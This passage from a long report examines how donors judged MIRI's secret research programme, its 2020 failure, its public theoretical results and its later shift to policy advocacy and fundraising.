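He considered whether donors should withhold money to make MIRI change its approach, but decided against it because he thought this was an uncooperative way to influence people. He preferred to give and tell MIRI his concerns. He also liked that MIRI was moving towards explaining its work more clearly. Two years later, MIRI announced that it would spend less time on explanation and keep most of its results private.

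### Clear research or research that is easy to explain

In the comments under Cotton-Barratt's explanation, Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member, anticipated part of the argument for secrecy. She said research starts as a vague idea in one person's mind and becomes an intuition that a few close colleagues share. Later, many people in the field find it interesting but disagree about its value. Finally, it becomes a clear result that everyone in the field recognizes as valuable. Salamon thought no work in AI safety had reached this last stage. She argued that funders' judgements are unreliable in such a young field, so researchers should not have to choose projects that others will find useful enough to keep funding.

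Cotton-Barratt replied that trying to explain an idea clearly improves the research, because it can reveal that the researcher didn't understand the idea. Salamon agreed that researchers should try to clarify the work they are already doing, but she worried that they might choose their research because it would be easy to explain. She guessed that MIRI spent about half of its research effort on making its ideas clear. Cotton-Barratt suspected that this effort was too small or badly directed, and that MIRI's researchers were not very good at explaining their thoughts. Another reader had come away from a MIRI workshop with ideas that he could describe at a party but not explain in writing.

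Salamon pointed out that a funder who asks only whether research makes sense to him rewards both researchers who clarify hard problems and those who pick easy ones, because he cannot easily tell them apart. Larks's demand for papers therefore risked encouraging researchers to pick easy problems. But a funder who asks for no explanation loses the benefit of encouraging researchers to clarify hard ones, and Cotton-Barratt's experience suggests that MIRI needed more pressure to explain itself.

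### A calculation for £10,000

Cotton-Barratt's explanation mostly listed considerations and gave one rough number. A volunteer group in Oxford tried to go further the following year. Sittler and Jacob L wrote in *Oxford Prioritisation Project Review* that the effective altruism community produced too many arguments that mentioned a consideration and too few that weighed considerations against one another. They hoped that having to give away £10,000 from the Centre for Effective Altruism would force their group to weigh them. Cotton-Barratt gave them a few hours of advice.

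The project ran from January to May 2017, and four of its nine members dropped out. The group had planned to choose its shortlist together by looking for the charities with the highest expected impact. Instead, the two organizers made what they called a "highly subjective" choice of four charities, based partly on hunches and partly on how intellectually interesting a particular charity would be to model.

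The group built a quantitative model for each of the four in the last few weeks. Bensinger (2017), in *June 2017 Newsletter*, told MIRI's supporters about the model that treated MIRI's work as a way of reducing existential risk. On the basis of the models, the group gave its money to 80,000 Hours, a career advice charity, rather than to MIRI, though Sittler and Jacob L themselves described the models as "extremely speculative".

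A comment in *Quant model for AI safety donations*, a forum discussion, shows the basic arithmetic of such a calculation. Suppose one additional researcher costs $1 million in pay, office space and administration, and lowers the risk of an existential catastrophe by one in a million. Each dollar then lowers the risk by one in a trillion, and a $1,000 donation by one in a billion.

The researcher's effect on risk is more uncertain than the researcher's cost. If the researcher costs $3 million instead, the donation achieves a third as much. An outsider can narrow that range by looking at budgets and asking about salaries, as one of Larks's readers did with MIRI. But if the researcher lowers the risk by one in a billion instead of one in a million, the donation achieves a thousandth as much, and outsiders have no comparable figures to check. A more detailed model can split this estimate into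 smaller ones, such as the chance that powerful AI resembles the idealized agents MIRI studied and the chance that its designers use MIRI's results. This makes it easier to see where two people disagree, but they still have to guess. Secrecy makes those guesses harder without making the cost harder to estimate.

The two Oxford organizers estimated that they had spent about 800 hours on the project between them, or one hour for every £12.50 they gave away. They guessed that between a quarter and three quarters of the project's value lay in what they themselves had learned, and they did not regard the donation as the main benefit. They believed that few people had read the models.

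## How the undisclosed research turned out and how later reviewers judged MIRI

In December 2020 MIRI told its supporters that the main research it had kept private had "largely failed". It gave few technical details, so outsiders could not examine the work. Larks declined to donate to MIRI that month and again a year later. By 2023 MIRI had made policy and public communication its priorities. Donors could then see much more of its work but still had trouble judging how much good it did.

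### What MIRI tried and gave up

Malo Bourgon (2020), MIRI's chief operating officer, reported the outcome in *2020 Updates and Strategy*, quoting an explanation by Nate Soares. The undisclosed research had looked for practical new foundations for AI that people could align with their goals, without relying on gradient descent. By then, neither Soares nor Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to make it their main work. Soares did not know whether MIRI had carried out the idea badly, whether the problem was too hard or whether the theory was wrong.

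Other researchers would want to know whether the theory was wrong or MIRI had merely carried it out badly. In the first case they should avoid the theory, and in the second a better team might succeed. They could not investigate this themselves, because Bourgon named no paper or software from the project.

Soares also thought the team was moving too slowly, given how soon general AI might arrive. He might have continued the same research if he had expected to have another 50 years. He and MIRI's other research leaders remained pessimistic about most of the alternatives other groups were pursuing.

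In December 2019 MIRI still felt its undisclosed research was making "steady progress", though it was disappointed by the concrete results. A year later its opinion had changed. Some staff were leaving, some were trying to rescue the project, and others had moved on to different experiments. Larks reported in 2021 that most of the engineers had left.

MIRI did not give up its mathematical work on agent foundations, though some outsiders thought it had. In a note added to his 2020 review, Larks described the failed undisclosed programme as agent foundations research. A MIRI employee corrected a similar misunderstanding on a forum. Outsiders could easily make such mistakes because they knew so little about the undisclosed programme. One reader who could list MIRI's public results from logical induction onwards wrote that almost all they knew about the private research was that it involved Haskell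 programmers.

MIRI did not report how much the programme cost. It spent about $19.5 million in total from 2017 to 2020, and the programme was its largest focus for most of that time. If half of that money went to the programme, the programme cost nearly $10 million.

### An employee's blunter account

Five years later, during a fundraiser on the Effective Altruism Forum, a MIRI employee described a "research push of 2020/2021" that "resulted in (essentially) nothing". They said many people had worked on the ambitious project, which aimed to develop a speculative idea that might have been amazing. They still thought it had been "absolutely the right bet", but stressed that this was a personal opinion.

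The employee's "push" was probably the programme that MIRI announced in 2018, but the dates do not quite match. MIRI began that programme in 2017 and cut it back at the end of 2020. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) states that the research it was scaling back was the programme announced in 2018, but no similar statement identifies the "push" as that programme.

MIRI's later history makes a separate large project unlikely. *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (Bourgon 2024) reports that MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 looking for better plans, talking to other researchers and supporting its older programmes on a smaller scale. It also helped set up shared offices for other AI safety groups. MIRI's staff was largest in 2020. The employee may have meant the programme's last year and the attempts to rescue it.

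*Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Kwa, 2023) describes a smaller project that came too late to be the one in question. Kwa joined in September 2022 and worked in a team that grew from three people to six. Soares advised the team one week in every six, for about four hours a day, which Kwa thought was "a pretty strange format".

### A good bet can still fail

The failure is little evidence that donors were right to refuse MIRI in 2018. Suppose a donor at the time thought the programme was equally likely to be promising, with a 10 percent chance of success, or unpromising, with a 1 percent chance. Out of 100 promising programmes, 90 would fail, and out of 100 unpromising ones, 99 would. Learning of the failure would therefore lower the donor's estimate that the programme had been promising from 50 percent to 48 percent (90 out of 189).

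Larks had refused to donate because donors could not check the research. He had not predicted that it would fail, and his reason would have applied equally if it had succeeded. A fairer test of his decision is whether a donor who could see the work would have acted differently.

Such a donor might have noticed in 2019 that the project was in trouble and stopped giving a year before MIRI gave up, or they might have kept giving. Nate Soares could see all the research, and he kept the project going until 2020 and still had some hope in the theory afterwards. He was not a neutral judge, because in the 2018 announcement he had traced the programme to his own ideas and those of Yudkowsky and Benya Fallenstein. An outside expert with no stake in these ideas might have lost patience sooner. Soares and Yudkowsky deserve credit for abandoning a project based partly on their own ideas.

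MIRI also decided against a formal fundraiser that winter because its plans were unsettled. This openness, like its admission of slow progress a year earlier, makes it less likely that MIRI stayed silent to hide wrongdoing and more likely that it had nothing worth publishing. The project may still have produced partial results that MIRI considered too dangerous to release.

The employee also believed that MIRI was "pretty calibrated" about its projects' chances of success, meaning that about 20 percent of the projects it gave a 20 percent chance would succeed. If donors could verify this, they could rely on MIRI's forecasts without seeing the research. But MIRI had not told donors what chance it gave the private programme, and it reported slower progress than expected in both 2019 and 2020. Its published forecasts for 2017 were right in two of three areas, though MIRI scored the results itself.

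Small donors had little influence on the programme. In 2020, as of late December, Open Philanthropy had given MIRI $4.38 million, more than two thirds of the total it had received that year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had given $903,000 and everyone else about $1.1 million. If small donors had given twice as much, MIRI would probably still have reached the same conclusion about the research.

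### What MIRI published in the meantime

MIRI's public research went better. Bourgon picked out two theories from 2020 as the most interesting, but warned that the public work was not representative of MIRI's research, most of which was still private.

One was Scott Garrabrant's theory of Cartesian frames. A Cartesian frame is a table with the agent's options as rows, the environment's as columns, and the resulting state of the world in each cell. Agents are usually described as having a fixed boundary, with information coming in and actions going out, but the same situation can fit several Cartesian frames. If two people carry a sofa upstairs, they could be a single agent with the staircase as its environment, or one of them could be the agent and the other part of the environment. This gives researchers a way to study agents made up of smaller agents, one of the problems in *Embedded Agency*.

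The other was infra-Bayesianism, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, which deals with a world too complicated for the reasoner to describe. Suppose a program has to predict a row of digits in which every second digit is a 1 and the others follow a pattern it cannot represent. An ordinary Bayesian reasoner considers only complete descriptions of the row, so all of its descriptions are wrong. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can describe only the predictable digits and leave the others open. The program then chooses the action that does best in the worst case its hypothesis allows.

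In 2021 Garrabrant published *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*, which Larks called excellent. It offers a new way to work out from data which of two things came first. Suppose that 90 percent of the digits sent down a noisy line are ones and the rest are zeros, and that the line flips one digit in ten at random. Sent zeros and ones are equally likely to be flipped, but half of the zeros that arrive are errors, compared with about 1 percent of the ones. Errors are therefore unrelated to what was sent but closely related to what arrived, and Garrabrant's method can treat this as a sign that the sent digit came first.

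The employee in the 2025 discussion called MIRI's agent foundations research a "slam dunk" and thought many of its ideas had become basic to how the field discusses agents. Some independent evidence supports this. Larks cited a count by Riedel and Deibel in which MIRI ranked third for citations in technical AI safety from 2016 to 2020. *Risks from Learned Optimization*, the 2019 paper on trained systems with goals of their own, also gave other researchers concepts they later used.

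The citation count is reasonable evidence that MIRI's public work was valuable, but weaker evidence that it was good value for money. CHAI ranked second and spent about a third as much as MIRI in 2019. The count also includes papers that predate MIRI's secrecy policy and so had more time to collect citations. Citations also can't show whether any of this research will make a future AI system safer.

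### Larks refuses again in 2020

Larks published his 2020 review just before MIRI announced that its private research had failed, so he didn't know about the failure when he reached his verdict. He discussed three posts or series of posts by MIRI's staff and found all of them insightful. One was Evan Hubinger's comparison of 11 proposals for building safe AI. Hubinger assessed whether each proposal sets a suitable training goal, whether the trained system would adopt that goal, and whether the system could compete with less safe ones. Larks thought the comparison did "a great job" and had not seen a post like it before.

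He also liked the reasoning behind Cartesian frames, but he did not discuss infra-Bayesianism. A year later, a reader pointed out the omission and noted that MIRI considered infra-Bayesianism one of its two most interesting public results of 2020. Larks agreed that he should perhaps have counted it as MIRI's work. The omission probably did not change his decision, but it shows that a reviewer could miss important research even when MIRI made it public.

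In his encoded verdict, Larks wrote that MIRI had good people and a good track record, and that the little it released was strong. But he could not endorse funding a large organization "without tangible evidence for many years". MIRI's secrecy counted against it more than in 2018, when it was newer and he still had recent public results to judge.

MIRI's finances gave him another reason not to donate. It spent about $7.5 million in 2020 and had $13.4 million in cash and pledges, or about 2.1 years' runway, more than the 18 months he thought reasonable. He planned a significant donation to CHAI, although it had about 1.8 years' runway. He also planned to give to the Long-Term Future Fund, and probably to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which supports university research groups.

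When MIRI announced that its undisclosed research had failed, Larks added a short note to his review and left readers to evaluate the news. In 2021 he explained that the failure had not changed his opinion much, because he had never given MIRI much credit for that research. A donor who had given MIRI the benefit of the doubt had more reason to reconsider.

### Secrecy matters less in 2021

By the end of 2021, large cryptocurrency donations had raised MIRI's cash and pledges to about $30 million. Larks calculated that this would last 5.2 years. MIRI was not asking for money, so donors had little reason to give even if they admired its research.

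Larks did not name MIRI in that year's decision. He wrote that many of the organizations doing the best research were companies or already had enough money, and that others did not disclose enough for him to evaluate them. The last two descriptions fit MIRI. His refusal therefore stood, but it is weaker evidence about the effect of secrecy than his earlier refusals, since MIRI's reserves alone could explain it.

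Larks gave his own money to the Long-Term Future Fund, even though he thought its public disclosure had been weak that year, and it had given him adequate information privately. This suggests he could accept an organization not disclosing much publicly if he had enough information himself. MIRI might have shown its work in confidence to a few reviewers, though Larks would have needed expert help to judge it.

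In 2021, his readers could not check what the fund had told him. He also had conflicts of interest that he could not disclose individually, and he asked readers not to treat his choice as a recommendation. Readers therefore had to take more of his judgement on trust than in his early reviews, which had given them enough information to disagree with him about MIRI.

Larks was puzzled by one of Yudkowsky's proposals, which was for a secret team of five good machine learning researchers to try out ideas that would probably fail. He asked, "isn't that MIRI?"

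### Flint's doubts about judging papers

In a long response to the 2020 review, Alex Flint admired Larks's work but questioned how well anyone could do it. Flint most wanted donors to fund research with "depth", meaning technical work that improves understanding of how to build beneficial AI. He thought Larks was right to rely on an informed sense of quality instead of counting papers. But he suspected that even the papers Larks had chosen varied greatly in depth, and he did not know how to assess this quickly.

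Flint asked which research from 2012 or 2018 had moved the field forward, and thought this was extremely difficult to answer even years later. If he was right, Larks's praise for MIRI's papers is also uncertain. Larks's demand for disclosure still makes sense, because outsiders can correct a mistaken opinion of research only if they can read it.

Flint disagreed more strongly with Larks's model of how the field would succeed, in which good papers attract new researchers, who write more good papers. He feared that rapid growth would make deep work harder. He compared a research field to a large company or computer program, where the surrounding mess keeps distracting people who want to do something important.

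This weakens Larks's objection that keeping the best research secret would make the field less attractive to newcomers. It also resembles MIRI's argument that researchers think better when they do not have to explain unfinished ideas. One reader replied that such noise was easier to ignore than Flint thought, and that constant pressure to publish was the bigger obstacle to deep work in universities. MIRI's private team did not have that pressure and still failed, but one failure is weak evidence against working this way.

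### Judging MIRI after its change of direction

Bourgon, by then MIRI's chief executive, said that MIRI had changed its priorities in 2023. It had less hope that anyone would solve the technical problem in time, and GPT-4 and its predecessor had impressed some of its staff more than they expected. Politicians and the public had also taken warnings about AI more seriously than MIRI had predicted. Its main goal was now an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people.

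The announcement included a dissent from within MIRI, which argued that MIRI's greater advantage was still in research and that it should do more technical work to support regulation. A reader asked how confident MIRI was that a research organization could succeed in policy. This was a fair question for donors, because proving good theorems is little evidence that an organization can persuade a government.

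In December 2025 MIRI held its first fundraiser in six years, seeking $6 million, including $1.6 million in matching funds from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (MIRI, 2025). It expected to end the year with $10 million in reserve and to spend about $8 million in 2026. By Larks's old calculation, the reserves would last 15 months, so they were no longer a reason not to donate.

Donors could read much of the work they would be funding. Yudkowsky and Soares had published a bestselling book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and MIRI's governance team had drafted an international agreement. But MIRI thought it was too early to assess the book's impact with confidence. Larks had always given little weight to outreach and distrusted policy campaigns aimed at the general public. A donor who followed his method closely might therefore decide again not to fund MIRI, for reasons unrelated to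 secrecy.

Disclosure still mattered to some donors. A reader commenting on the fundraising post on the Effective Altruism Forum asked for a list of MIRI's outputs and budgets over several years. The reader thought MIRI could at least describe its dangerous projects in general terms, such as how many hours it had spent on them, and argued that secrecy might be acceptable to a few large donors but was a poor way to raise substantial sums from the public.

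The employee replied that MIRI published no complete lists because it wanted the freedom to try many unusual projects without justifying each one in full, not because it feared spreading dangerous ideas. The employee added that donors who wanted to buy a clearly defined result "should rightly send fewer of their dollars to MIRI". The reader objected that other charities also change their plans often and still answer questions about their successes, failures and costs.

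The employee then named the two successes and the failure, but could not offer an analogy to help outsiders predict MIRI's next projects, because MIRI intended to try things it had never done before. The answer is honest, but it leaves donors in much the same position as in 2018. They can see MIRI's books and treaty drafts, but they still have to trust its judgement about how to spend further donations.

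MIRI also had more competition for donors' money. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) recalled struggling to find worthy applications when he first advised the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2021. In 2025 he saw more good ones than the fund could support. He wrote his guide for donors to use with their own views about which causes and methods work best, so a donor considering MIRI must first decide whether public warnings and a treaty are the right way to reduce the danger.

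One donor who had already decided this, and wanted a global ban on superintelligence until someone proved it safe, recommended MIRI's writing on the dangers of AI. That recommendation doesn't show that the donor thought MIRI needed more money. In the discussion of *Stop donating to AI safety research*, a commenter said that lobbying is opaque, which makes it hard to tell who does it well. The commenter's favourite lobbying group was ControlAI, because it wrote a lot about its work and the commenter liked what it wrote.
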